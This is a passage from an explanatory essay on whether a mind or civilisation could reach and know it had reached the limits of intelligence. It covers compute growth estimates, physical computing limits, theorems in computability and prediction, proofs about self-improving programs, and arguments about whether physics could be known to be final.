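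Laughlin doubts that these problems add up to a hard limit like the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns, with each further improvement requiring more resources than the last. Bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, and the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth takes this as a sign that the design is already mature. But evolution could only modify existing parts, so the similarity suggests at most that brains are near the best arrangement of neurons.

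### How much better machines could get

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, estimates in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) how much software, chips and chip production could improve. It sets aside human obstacles such as regulation.

The software estimate starts from the brain. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ arithmetic steps, each of which adds or multiplies two numbers and so takes many single-bit operations. It assumed that GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would take 10²⁹ steps to train, because this would make the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If a step of GPT-6's training is as useful as a step of human learning, people learn with 100,000 times less computing, so software has room to become at least that much more efficient.

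The brain is probably not the limit either. People spend little of their time on focused study and could learn from better material, and evolution found the brain's methods by blind search. For these reasons, Forethought allows for another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, which brings the total to 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

For chips, Forethought starts from Landauer's principle, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule at room temperature. An arithmetic step on 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and gives out 8, so it erases at least 8 bits, and Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate results. The limit is therefore

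3 × 10²⁰ ÷ 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic steps per joule

Forethought puts 2025 chips at about 10¹³ steps per joule. The limit for computing that erases information is about three million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. Present chip technology could deliver only about two of those orders of magnitude, and the rest would need new technology. Reversible computing, which avoids erasure, might exceed this limit.

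The same figures allow a rough comparison with the brain, which runs on about 20 watts and so uses roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ joules in 30 years. If it performs 10²⁴ steps in that time, that is about 5 × 10¹³ steps per joule, which is five times Forethought's figure for chips but still about 600,000 times below the limit.

The third way to increase effective compute is to make more chips and power them. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and Forethought suggests that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these give a factor of 300,000, which Forethought rounds down to five orders of magnitude. Capturing the Sun's whole output would add another nine, or 14 in total.

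Better software alone could therefore increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, and better software and chips together by 18. Adding more chips would raise the total to 23 if they ran on energy captured on Earth, or 32 if they ran on all the Sun's energy.

### Checking the estimate against newer data

Forethought calls its work a rough research note, and the software estimate is the weakest part. It ranges from 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, a millionfold spread, and most of it comes from a judgement about how much better than the brain a learner could be. It also leaves out evolution, which gave the newborn's brain a structure that helps it learn, so 10²⁴ steps may understate what human learning requires.

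Forethought's assumption that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ steps to train looks too high. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that earlier GPT models were each roughly 100 times larger than the last, but GPT-5 broke the pattern. GPT-5's final training run was even smaller than GPT-4.5's, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. By mid-2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ steps, 200 times fewer than Forethought assumed. At the recent growth rate of about fivefold a year, training runs would reach 10²⁹ steps in about 2029.

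Using the smaller run in Forethought's calculation would lower its midpoint from 12 orders of magnitude to about 10. But the comparison makes sense only if the model has learned as much as a person. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six models tested in November 2026, including GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The efficiency gap may therefore be larger than an estimate based on the number of training steps.

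The chip figure is more reliable. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.4 to 2.1 × 10¹² steps per joule for the best chips of October 2024, using 16-bit numbers. Chips can usually do more steps per joule with the 8-bit numbers that Forethought has in mind. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, updated in 2026, still estimates the improvement at roughly 40 per cent a year, which would have doubled the 2024 figures by late 2026. Forethought's 10¹³ was probably too high for 2025, but correcting it would add less than one order of magnitude to the room for improvement. At 40 per cent a year, chips would take about 45 years to gain 6.5 orders of magnitude.

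The limit may be harder to approach than Forethought's calculation implies. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives a practical limit of about 10*kT* per bit, which is 14 times Landauer's minimum and would reduce the room for improvement by just over one order of magnitude. Moving data also takes far more energy than arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an example in which adding two numbers takes 20 femtojoules but fetching them from memory takes 1.3 nanojoules, more than 60,000 times as much. A chip with perfectly efficient arithmetic would save very little energy if it still had to fetch its data this way.

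### Why progress might stop early

The table lists the six places where Ord thinks AI progress could level off, in his order. The last column, on what would allow further progress, is an addition.

| What sets the limit | What the limit means | What would allow further progress |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | No possible reasoner could do better | Nothing |
| Resources | The hardware and algorithms are the best possible for the matter and energy available | More matter and energy |
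| The type of hardware | Silicon chips, for example, are as good as they can be | Another type of hardware |
| The type of algorithm | Neural networks, for example, are as good as they can be | Another type of algorithm |
| Training data | The data lack information that some skills require | New observations or experiments |
| The starting system | The first AI in the process has flaws that its successors cannot overcome | A different starting point |

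Only the first two are limits on what nature allows, and only the second corresponds to the frontier for stated resources. A limit on hardware could be far below that frontier. By Forethought's figures, if engineers improved the energy efficiency of present chips 200-fold and found no successor to them, efficiency would stop rising while it was still about 15,000 times below the Landauer limit. Similarly, axons cannot get much thinner, but other materials could carry signals faster.

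Ord's mathematics helps to explain why a plateau does not reveal its own cause. A simple model of growth that levels off is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*

where *A* is capability, *t* is time, *k* sets the speed of growth and *K* is the level at which growth stops. While *A* is small, the second term hardly matters and growth is exponential. As *A* approaches *K*, the two terms cancel. Ord notes that the second term could represent a system running out of room for improvement because it is nearly perfect, or one struggling with its own size and complexity. The curve is the same in both cases, so someone who measured it exactly could work out *K* but not whether anything better was possible.

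Progress can also stop accelerating while capability is still far below its maximum. Suppose each AI designs a better one, and each round takes less time than the last. Rewriting the software around a fixed model takes seconds, improving how a model is trained takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Ord thinks each kind of round has a minimum time. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, a constant percentage gain per round produces steady exponential growth.

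He also warns that intelligence explosions, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, may not all end at the same level. Two civilisations that start with different machines could stop at different levels.

### How soon could growth reach the limits?

Several physicists have calculated how long computing could keep growing exponentially. Most use Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every 18 months to two years.

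| Estimate | Growth assumed | Limit | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krauss and Starkman | Moore's law | All the computing a civilisation could do in the future | 600 years at most |
| Krauss, later | Moore's law | The same | Less than 400 years |
| Lloyd, quoted by Vinding | Doubling every two years | One kilogram at its maximum speed | 250 years |
| Levitin and Toffoli | Moore's law | The quantum limit on processor speed | 75 to 80 years |

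Krauss and Starkman's figure of 600 years matches a doubling time of 18 months, because going from a single bit to their limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits takes 399 doublings, or 599 years. In *The future of growth*, Vinding (2017) reports Krauss's later, lower figure and attributes part of the difference to the fact that computing power has already been growing this way for a century or more. That would only reduce 600 years to about 500, which leaves the rest of the difference unexplained.

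The 250 years that Vinding uses come from Lloyd, who called it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long. A laptop in 2000 performed about 10¹⁰ operations per second, roughly 40 orders of magnitude below the maximum for a kilogram. Closing that gap takes 133 doublings, or about 266 years at two years each. The laptop's memory was only 21 orders of magnitude below its maximum and would reach it in about 140 years. In Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers*, Lev Levitin gives the shortest time, 80 years. That allows only 40 doublings at two years each, or 12 orders of magnitude, so he and Tommaso Toffoli must have assumed a much smaller gap than Lloyd did.

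The dates depend more on the growth rate than on the exact limit. Raising a limit a thousandfold adds only ten doublings, or 20 years at Lloyd's rate, while halving the growth rate doubles the time needed to reach it. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, as the Google DeepMind report estimates, it would use up Forethought's 23 orders of magnitude in 23 years.

Energy use has grown much more slowly. Vinding describes a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed growth of 2.3 per cent a year, or about tenfold a century. At that rate, humanity would need the Sun's whole output after 1,350 years and that of every star in the galaxy after 2,500. Vinding points out that humanity could not reach every star that soon, because the galaxy is 100,000 light years across.

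Krauss and Starkman's date has the same problem. Their limit includes energy from matter billions of light years away, but in 600 years a civilisation could spread no more than 600 light years, so growth would have to slow long before then. Their date is the latest that Moore's law could end, not a forecast of when anyone will reach the limits.

### Must the ceiling be far above humans?

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) questions whether the limits of intelligence are as remote as those of computing. He accepts that machines will probably surpass people, and that physics limits electronic machines less tightly than it limits brains. But he argues that intelligence may have other limits that emerge from its complexity. His analogy is Dunbar's number, a limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships per person, estimated from an observed correlation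 between brain size and social group size in primates. He sees no reason to think humans are near the limit of intelligence, but little reason to think the limit must be far above them.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that limits certainly exist but may be too far away to matter in practice. Machines could improve for so long before reaching them that people would still see an intelligence explosion. Walsh could accept this as a possibility, because neither he nor Yampolskiy shows how far away the limits are.

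More computing power does not settle the question either. Walsh argues that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has tried the experiment, and that a dog might learn to play a decent game with thousands of years to practise. He adds that most intelligence tests have time limits, so extra speed would raise a person's score. His reply is good if intelligence includes speed, but it does not show that speed can replace an ability the dog's brain lacks.

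The evidence is better for particular tasks. Machines have outperformed every person at chess and on some problems in mathematics, so the limit for those tasks must be above human level. Walsh's doubt is still reasonable for tasks where nobody has seen performance much above the best human's.

Walsh also argues that returns may diminish. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, an AI could improve itself for ever and never become more than twice as intelligent. Yampolskiy answers that diminishing improvements do not always add up to a finite total. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually passes every number, but it takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10 and about 10⁴³ to pass 100. A civilisation whose progress followed this series would face no limit, but its progress would eventually become too slow to notice.

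## Can a mind prove that no better mind is possible?

A civilisation whose progress had slowed almost to nothing would still not know whether a better design existed. To be certain, it would need a proof that no better design exists, which is the third condition for knowing it had reached the limit. Theorems in logic and computer science show that no general method can supply such proofs. But they do not rule out proofs in particular cases, and a small enough class of minds could be settled by testing them all.

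### A sequence that defeats its predictor

Most of these theorems rely on a diagonal argument, which uses a method that supposedly always works to build a case where that method fails. Suppose a program predicts each symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s by choosing whichever has appeared more often so far, or 0 if they are tied. Someone can defeat it by always making the next symbol the opposite of its prediction.

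| Sequence so far | Forecast | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence continues 101010 for ever. The program gets every symbol wrong, although a child would soon spot the pattern. A programmer could add a rule for alternating sequences, but the improved program would still fail on a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of its forecast. Such a sequence exists for every program that always gives a forecast, however sophisticated.

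Legg (2006) explains in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a prediction program can be defeated even if it guesses at random. Whoever builds the sequence can calculate how likely the program is to guess each symbol and make the less likely one come next. The program then does no better than a coin toss.

The same trick shows that there is no best predictor if predictors can be any length. Adding one instruction improves any predictor: while the data match the old predictor's opposite sequence, forecast that sequence's next symbol, and otherwise carry on as before. The new predictor eventually gets right every sequence the old one did, plus the opposite sequence.

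People, like the opposite sequence, can defy a prediction. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* quotes the logician Kurt Gödel, who thought that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that a mischievous person who learned it could act to refute it. The paper adds that no predictor could foresee all its own actions before taking them, because it needs some minimum number of steps to reach each result and cannot foresee that result in fewer.

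### How complex must a good predictor be?

Legg counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if its forecasts are all correct from some point on, even if nobody knows when that point has come. He allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data. He asks how complex a predictor must be to learn every sequence whose Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, is at most *n* bits.

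A very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always forecasts 0 learns any sequence that is all 0s after some point, however complicated the beginning is. But no simple predictor can learn every sequence up to a high complexity. For any predictor, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's forecast, so the predictor never learns it. A short program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and reversing each forecast, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits, this opposite sequence must have a complexity above *n*, so the predictor's own complexity must be about *n* or more.

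Predictors of roughly this size exist. One runs every program of up to *n* bits side by side and looks for one whose output matches the data so far. But some programs stall without producing another symbol, and no general method can identify them. Legg solves this by writing into the predictor how many of the programs never stall. The predictor waits until that many have produced enough symbols, then ignores the others. Writing down this number takes about *n* bits. It is a definite number, but no general method can calculate it, so the argument shows that a powerful predictor exists but not how to build it.

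Legg's next theorem is about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that let a computer check whether a proof is valid. Every consistent formal system has a threshold such that, when *n* is above it, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to complexity *n*, even though infinitely many predictors do.

The proof uses an imagined search. Suppose a description of the formal system, together with instructions for listing its proofs, takes 1,000 bits, and let *n* be one million. A program could go through every possible proof in order until it found one showing that some predictor learns all sequences up to a million bits, then print that predictor. Writing the number one million in binary takes only 20 bits, so the program would be little more than 1,000 bits long. If it finished, it would be a description of the predictor it printed, but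 any predictor with that power has a complexity of about a million bits. So if the system proves only true statements of this kind, no such proof exists and the search never finishes.

Legg estimates that the threshold is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. That is the length of 125 characters of text, or about two lines. He concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He also extends the results to agents that choose actions to gain rewards, because such agents have to predict the consequences of their actions.

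The theorem matters less in practice than this low threshold suggests. Legg shows that sequences that only a complex predictor can learn are extremely slow to compute. One simple predictor can learn every sequence whose first *n* symbols take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce for all large enough *n*. At *n* = 400, 2ⁿ already exceeds the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd calculated for the history of the observable universe, so nature may never produce the difficult sequences. But the simple predictor is far too slow to use, because after seeing *n* symbols it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. A predictor with realistic time limits still fails on the sequence that reverses each of its forecasts, and a rival with only slightly more computing power could produce that sequence, since reversing a forecast takes almost no computation.

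Legg's theorem also limits proofs of how powerful a predictor is, not proofs that it is the best. Someone might prove that one predictor beats every rival in some class without being able to prove how complex a sequence it can learn. Conversely, a proof that a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 500 bits would not rule out another predictor of the same size that learns more.

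### The shortest program

*The Limits of Mathematics* (Chaitin, 1997) examines whether a program can be proved the best, judged only by its length. Chaitin calls a program elegant if no shorter program has the same output. Every output has at least one elegant program, so there are infinitely many elegant programs. But a formal system whose own program is *N* characters long cannot prove that any program longer than *N* + 410 characters is elegant. The number 410 applies to a version of the programming language LISP that Chaitin designed for the purpose.

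For a formal system of 10,000 characters, Chaitin adds 410 more to make a program of 10,410. This program calculates its own length by measuring the formal system and adding 410. It then searches the system's proofs for one showing that some program longer than 10,410 characters is elegant, meaning that no shorter program produces the same output. If it finds such a proof, it runs the longer program and gives the same output. But the program doing the search is shorter, so the longer program isn't elegant and the system has proved something false. A system that proves only true statements therefore can't prove that any program longer than 10,410 characters is elegant.

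Trying all the shorter programs would not settle the matter. Most would stop quickly with the wrong output, but some might still be running after a billion years, and one of those might yet print the right output. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

A mind could prove more by adopting new axioms, but it would need some reason to believe them. Chaitin thinks mathematicians should sometimes accept useful principles without proof, as physicists do, and be ready to withdraw them. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that at the time had much computer evidence behind it but no proof. Someone who relies on an unproved principle may have good reason to be confident in it, but cannot be certain.

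### Problems with no fastest program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves such a problem there is another that is much faster on all large enough inputs. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) gives an example in which, for any program that takes *T* steps, there is another that takes about log *T*. If the first program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on some large input, the second might take a few thousand. A third program improves on the second in the same way, though perhaps only on still larger inputs, and the series never ends.

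This is consistent with the argument that a machine of fixed size has a best program, because the faster programs in Blum's series keep getting longer and eventually no longer fit in the machine. His theorem applies to a civilisation that can always add more memory.

Blum's problems are also artificial. Monroe (2009), in *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability*, points out that Blum constructed them solely to have this property, and that researchers have paid less attention to natural problems. One natural example is multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two 2 by 2 grids uses eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that uses seven. Applying his method repeatedly to *n* by *n* grids takes a number of steps proportional to about *n*²·⁸¹ instead of *n*³. Later work by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd, which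 Monroe cites, showed that there is no best method of this type. Improvement could therefore continue for ever and still approach a limit, since the power of *n* can never fall below 2 because a program has to read all the numbers in the grids.

There may be no best method of proof either. Some statements are true whatever their parts mean, such as "it is raining or it is not raining". A few of these are so long and complicated that even their shortest proofs may be enormous. A proof system for such statements is optimal if its shortest proofs are never much longer than those of any other system, meaning that their length is at most a fixed power of the other system's. Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák asked in 1989 whether an optimal system exists, and *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (2026) still treats the question as open.

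If there is no best method of proof, then for every method there is another that makes some proofs dramatically shorter. A mind that kept to one method, however good, could always do better by changing it. Monroe thinks there is probably no best method, because of a parallel with Turing's result. Any program that identifies programs that never stop must miss at least one, and adding the missing one to its list gives a better program. He suspects that putting a time limit on a problem of this kind changes it from one with no solution to one with no best solution. He calls the parallel weak evidence, and the claim that no best method exists remains a conjecture.

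### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. Wolpert (2007) showed in *Physical limits of inference* that no intellect inside the universe could do this reliably, even if the universe were deterministic. He makes no assumptions about the laws of physics, so the result would also apply to a mind with unlimited computing power or faster-than-light signals.

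The clearest version is in Wolpert (2017), *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*. An inference device has a setup, which includes the question it is considering, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. Both depend on the history of the universe, because the device is part of it. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. For example, a forecaster infers whether the sky will be cloudy or clear at noon if one setup always gives the right answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another always gives the right answer to "Will it be clear?" The definition covers observation, memory and control as well as prediction, and it counts answers that are right by accident.

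No device can infer its own conclusion. If someone asks it "Will you answer no?", yes and no are both wrong. A second device might be able to predict the first one's answer, but the two together form a larger device with the same problem.

Two devices cannot both infer each other either, provided they are distinguishable, meaning that any setup of one can occur alongside any setup of the other. Suppose someone asks Bob whether Alice will say yes, and asks Alice whether Bob will say no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them must be wrong, however intelligent they are.

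Wolpert also defines strong inference, in which one device can reproduce another's entire behaviour: for every setup of the second device, the first can make that setup occur and correctly predict the second's conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. A universal device would strongly infer every other device and infer every other quantity in its world, so a world can contain at most one. Wolpert jokingly calls these results a "monotheism theorem".

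Even a single universal device is restricted, because the same device a moment later counts as a copy of it. Wolpert proves that a device can strongly infer a copy of itself only if it has infinitely many setups. A universal device would therefore have to be infinite, so no finite mind could be one, and it could be universal at only one moment.

A finite mind could still be the best. Every device fails to infer itself, so that failure does not rank any device below another. But two distinguishable minds cannot both prove their superiority by perfectly predicting each other.

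The limit also depends heavily on whether accuracy must be guaranteed. Wolpert constructs two distinguishable devices that infer each other with an accuracy arbitrarily close to perfect, but not exactly perfect. This is possible because the combinations of questions that would force one of them to be wrong almost never occur. The limit is much stronger if each device has two equally likely setups and the setup of one is independent of the other's. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means always right, the product of the two accuracies then cannot exceed 1/4. For example, both devices could score 1/2, which means being right 75 per cent of the time.

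### Minds that check their own improvements

A mind that redesigned itself repeatedly would want to know whether each change was an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program can approve every real improvement and reject everything else if the proposed changes can depend on the program's verdict. For example, a change could contain a copy of the checking program, run it on itself, and then make the mind worse if the verdict is approval or better if it is rejection. The checker would either approve a harmful change or reject a real improvement, even if it used exactly the right measure of improvement.

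Other recent results apply similar reasoning to what a mind can know about its own ability. According to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), an agent with limited resources has no general procedure for certifying how well it would perform across unseen tasks. Ganguly's *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) argues that an algorithmic agent cannot always verify how far ahead it can predict.

All three results concern procedures that would have to work in every case. A particular improvement may still have a proof, just as Turing's result still allows a proof that a simple loop will run for ever.

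A checker can avoid approving bad changes if it is allowed to miss some good ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a self-improving program, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates his guarantee that each such rewrite is "globally optimal". This means that, given the machine's axioms and goals, making the rewrite now is better than continuing to search for a different one, not that the resulting machine is the best possible. If the machine stops finding proofs, it may have reached the best design or only the limit of what its axioms can prove.

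### A program nearly as fast as the best

The most encouraging result about proving that one is near the top comes from Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. He describes a single program that solves any precisely stated problem almost as fast as the fastest program that provably solves it. If that program has a proven time limit of *t* steps on some input, Hutter's takes at most

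5*t* + *d* × (the time needed to calculate *t*) + *c*

steps, where *d* and *c* do not depend on the input. For many practical problems *t* is quick to calculate, so on large enough inputs the first term is the only one that matters.

The program divides its time between three jobs. It spends 10 per cent searching all possible proofs for any that show some program solves the problem within some time limit. It spends another 10 per cent calculating these limits for the given input, and the remaining 80 per cent running whichever program has the lowest limit found so far. It runs this program for a fixed number of steps and, if there is no answer, starts again with twice as many. The restarts can bring the time spent on this third job to four times the limit, and because the job gets only 80 per cent of the program's time, the overall total can reach five times the limit.

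Hutter's program works even if nobody has discovered the fastest program. Suppose there is an undiscovered way to multiply *n* by *n* grids of numbers in about *n*² log *n* steps, and that it has a proof of correctness. On large enough grids, Hutter's program would take about five times as long as this method. This guarantee is consistent with Blum's theorem because it covers only programs that have a proof of correctness.

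The drawback is the constant *c*, which doubles with every bit in the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, *c* is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps, so a "large enough" problem may be larger than any physical computer could handle. Hutter suggests that cleverer ways of searching for proofs could reduce the constants, and that the program might become practical for some narrower classes of problem.

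The program also cannot prove its own correctness in the system it uses. It relies on whatever that system proves, so a proof that it always gives the right answer would also prove the system consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. People can follow Hutter's argument from outside the system, but only by using assumptions that the system does not contain.

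Even without these problems, the program would not show that a mind had reached the frontier. A rival five times as fast would be better by any measure that counts speed. Hutter adds that his theorem does not help with poorly specified problems, and being intelligent is one of these until someone settles how to measure intelligence. But the theorem does show that a program can be proved close to the best in a very large class, even though nobody has examined most of the programs in it.

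### Testing every rival

Exhaustive search can sometimes provide the complete proof that the other methods cannot. It needs a finite list of rival programs, a guarantee that each will stop, and a score that a computer can calculate. A time limit provides the guarantee, because a program that has not answered by the deadline fails the task. The time limit also means that Chaitin's theorem does not apply, because the difficulty there comes from shorter programs that might take any length of time to produce the right output.

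There are 1,024 programs of exactly 10 bits. Testing each on 100 tasks, with a limit of 1,000 steps per task, would take about 100 million steps, which an ordinary computer could do in a second or so. We would then know that the highest-scoring program was the best in its class. The score could be a version of Legg and Hutter's universal measure with a fixed list of tasks and weights, but not the measure itself, which is uncomputable.

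The number of steps doubles with every added bit. The same test would take about 10²³ steps for 60-bit programs, and by 400 bits it would take more steps than Lloyd's total for the universe. Yet 400 bits is only 50 characters of text, and it seems unlikely that a program for the best possible mind would be so short.

Hutter mentions an agent he designed earlier that outperforms every agent limited to *t* steps and *l* bits. Its own running time is proportional to *t* × 2ˡ, which is far beyond the limit of *t* steps. Exhaustive search in general exceeds its candidates' limits in the same way, because a mind limited to *t* steps cannot use them to test every rival with the same limit. A much larger mind could perhaps certify a small one as the best of its size, but it would need a still larger mind to certify it in turn.

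A mind might get round this with a proof that covers many rivals at once. Mathematicians have proved some methods optimal without testing every alternative. The theorems above rule out a procedure that would succeed for every mind and every measure, but they don't prevent a mind from finding such a proof about itself.

### Certainty and high confidence

A proof would still leave some doubt. The axioms might be inconsistent, or a hardware fault might have made a faulty proof look valid. Repeated checks can make an undetected error extremely unlikely, but not impossible. If certainty means having no doubt at all, no mind can meet the third condition, but nor can any mind be certain of the result of a long calculation. A mind that accepts ordinary mathematical proof as certain could meet the condition for small or specially structured classes of rivals. Nobody knows how to meet it for the class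 of all minds that physics allows with given resources, but nobody has proved that it's impossible.

Testing a sample of rivals gives only limited confidence. Suppose a mind tests 1,000 designs chosen at random and finds none better than itself. If 0.3 per cent of all designs were better, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of missing them all, so the mind can be fairly confident that the true share is smaller. But there are about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ designs of 400 bits, so a share below 0.3 per cent could still include up to about 8 × 10¹¹⁷ better designs, and a single one would mean that the mind was not the best. Good designs are also likely to be very rare, so random sampling is an especially poor way to find them.

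A better approach is to compare the mind's score with a maximum that nothing can exceed. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the mind scores 0.98, no rival can beat it by more than 0.02. The mind can estimate its score without proving it. Tests on 10,000 tasks, drawn at random according to the measure, would give its average score to within about 0.014 with 95 per cent confidence. The mind could then be highly confident that no design is much better by that measure, even counting designs nobody has thought of.

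This works only when the mind's score is close to the maximum. On tasks such as predicting chaotic systems, even the best possible mind may score far below 1. A mind that scored 0.6 on such tasks could not tell from its score alone whether it was at the frontier or well short of it.

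## Could a civilisation know that its physics is final?

Even a proof that one design beats every rival would cover only the rivals that a civilisation believed possible, so certainty also requires the second condition, final knowledge of physical law. In *Chronic Incompleteness, Final Theory Claims, and the Lack of Free Parameters* (2018), the philosopher of physics Richard Dawid describes a final theory as one that no data gathered in this world could contradict. A civilisation would need to have such a theory and know that it was final.

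### Where the limits rely on missing physics

Every limit on matter depends on some physical laws. The maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for a kilogram, for example, would change if quantum mechanics failed under extreme conditions. Lloyd makes clear that compressing his one-kilogram computer would take his calculations beyond tested theory. Its energy density would rise to the level at which the electromagnetic and weak forces merge, then to the level at which physicists expect the strong force to join them, and finally to the Planck scale, where gravity and quantum effects are both important. Experiments support the first merger, but nobody has tested a theory of what happens beyond it.

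Lloyd leaves the black-hole limits to a future theory of quantum gravity. They depend largely on what happens to information that falls into a black hole. If the hole destroyed it, nobody could get an answer out of a black hole used as a computer. Lloyd cites work in string theory suggesting that the information escapes, in altered form, in the hole's radiation.

New physics might also allow things that nobody can yet describe. *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (2025) describes a hypothetical future theory in which the basic objects are 93-dimensional springs. Present evidence supports no claim about such springs, so a list of possible machines based on that evidence would leave out every machine that relied on the springs.

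### Theories nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists should expect to be missing important theories that fit the evidence as well as the accepted ones. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. His entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, traces the worry back to earlier thinkers, including the physicist Pierre Duhem. Duhem considered experiments meant to decide whether light was a stream of particles or a wave. He pointed out that disproving one idea would not prove the other, because light might be something else. Quantum theory later gave an account of light that matched neither picture.

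Some philosophers have tried to show that every theory has a rival that makes exactly the same predictions. Newton's physics, for instance, predicts the same observations whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed. Stanford finds such rivals unconvincing, because Newton's followers could drop the claim about absolute motion. Such rivals also matter little for the limits of intelligence, since two theories that make the same predictions about every possible observation also make the same predictions about what any computer will do.

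Stanford's own argument concerns rival theories that fit all the evidence so far but that later evidence could distinguish from the accepted theory. Physicists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's and then to today's. At each stage, the available evidence also supported the theory that would later take over, but nobody had considered it. Stanford infers that today's theories probably have rivals of this kind too, though he accepts that the historical evidence for this is fallible.

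Philip Kitcher replies that critics should produce a rival theory before they ask anyone to doubt an existing one. This is sensible advice for scientists who need a theory to work with, but it doesn't help a civilisation that claims to have final knowledge, because that claim implies that no better theory exists, even one nobody has thought of.

Other critics object that individual scientists may fail to think of an alternative even when science as a whole does not. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, finds two answers to this objection inadequate. He adds that Stanford gives no evidence that the theories scientists accept now have plausible rivals. That criticism is fair for much of science, but fundamental physics is an exception because physicists have not yet reconciled general relativity with quantum mechanics, so they already have reason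 to think that a theory is missing.

Chakravartty, in *What You Don't Know Can't Hurt You* (2008), calls Stanford's argument a red herring and says that a more selective realism, on which we believe only some parts of a theory, is arguably immune to Stanford's problem. Magnus, in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record* (2009), disagrees because he thinks the problem reveals why science falls short when it does. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) uses the history of science to support a more hopeful prediction, that wherever present physics can successfully distinguish what happens in one region of space and time from what happens in another, future physics will be able to do so too.

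These replies defend what theories get right about things people have observed. But a claimed limit must hold for every possible arrangement of matter, including those nobody has tried. Special relativity agrees with Newtonian mechanics at low speeds, as Dawid notes. It still introduced a maximum speed, which Newtonian mechanics lacked. A future theory could likewise agree with every experiment so far but set a different limit on computing.

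### What a failed search can show

If physicists search long and hard for a rival to their best theory and find none, that can be evidence for the theory even if nobody has tested it, as Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger prove in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2014). The failed search suggests that few rivals exist, and the fewer there are, the more likely the theory is to be right.

Let *T* mean that the theory agrees with all past and future observations, and *F* that scientists have found no alternative. For each number *k*, let *y*ₖ be the probability that exactly *k* rivals exist. Let *t*ₖ be the probability of *T* if there are *k* rivals, and *f*ₖ the probability that the search finds none of them. For a problem of known difficulty,

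P(*T* and *F*) − P(*T*) P(*F*) = ½ Σ *y*ᵢ*y*ₖ(*t*ᵢ − *t*ₖ)(*f*ᵢ − *f*ₖ)

where the sum runs over every pair of possible numbers of rivals. More rivals make it no more likely that the theory is right, and no more likely that the search finds nothing. The two brackets therefore never have opposite signs, so no term is negative. As long as at least one is positive, P(*T* given *F*) is greater than P(*T*), which means that the failed search supports the theory.

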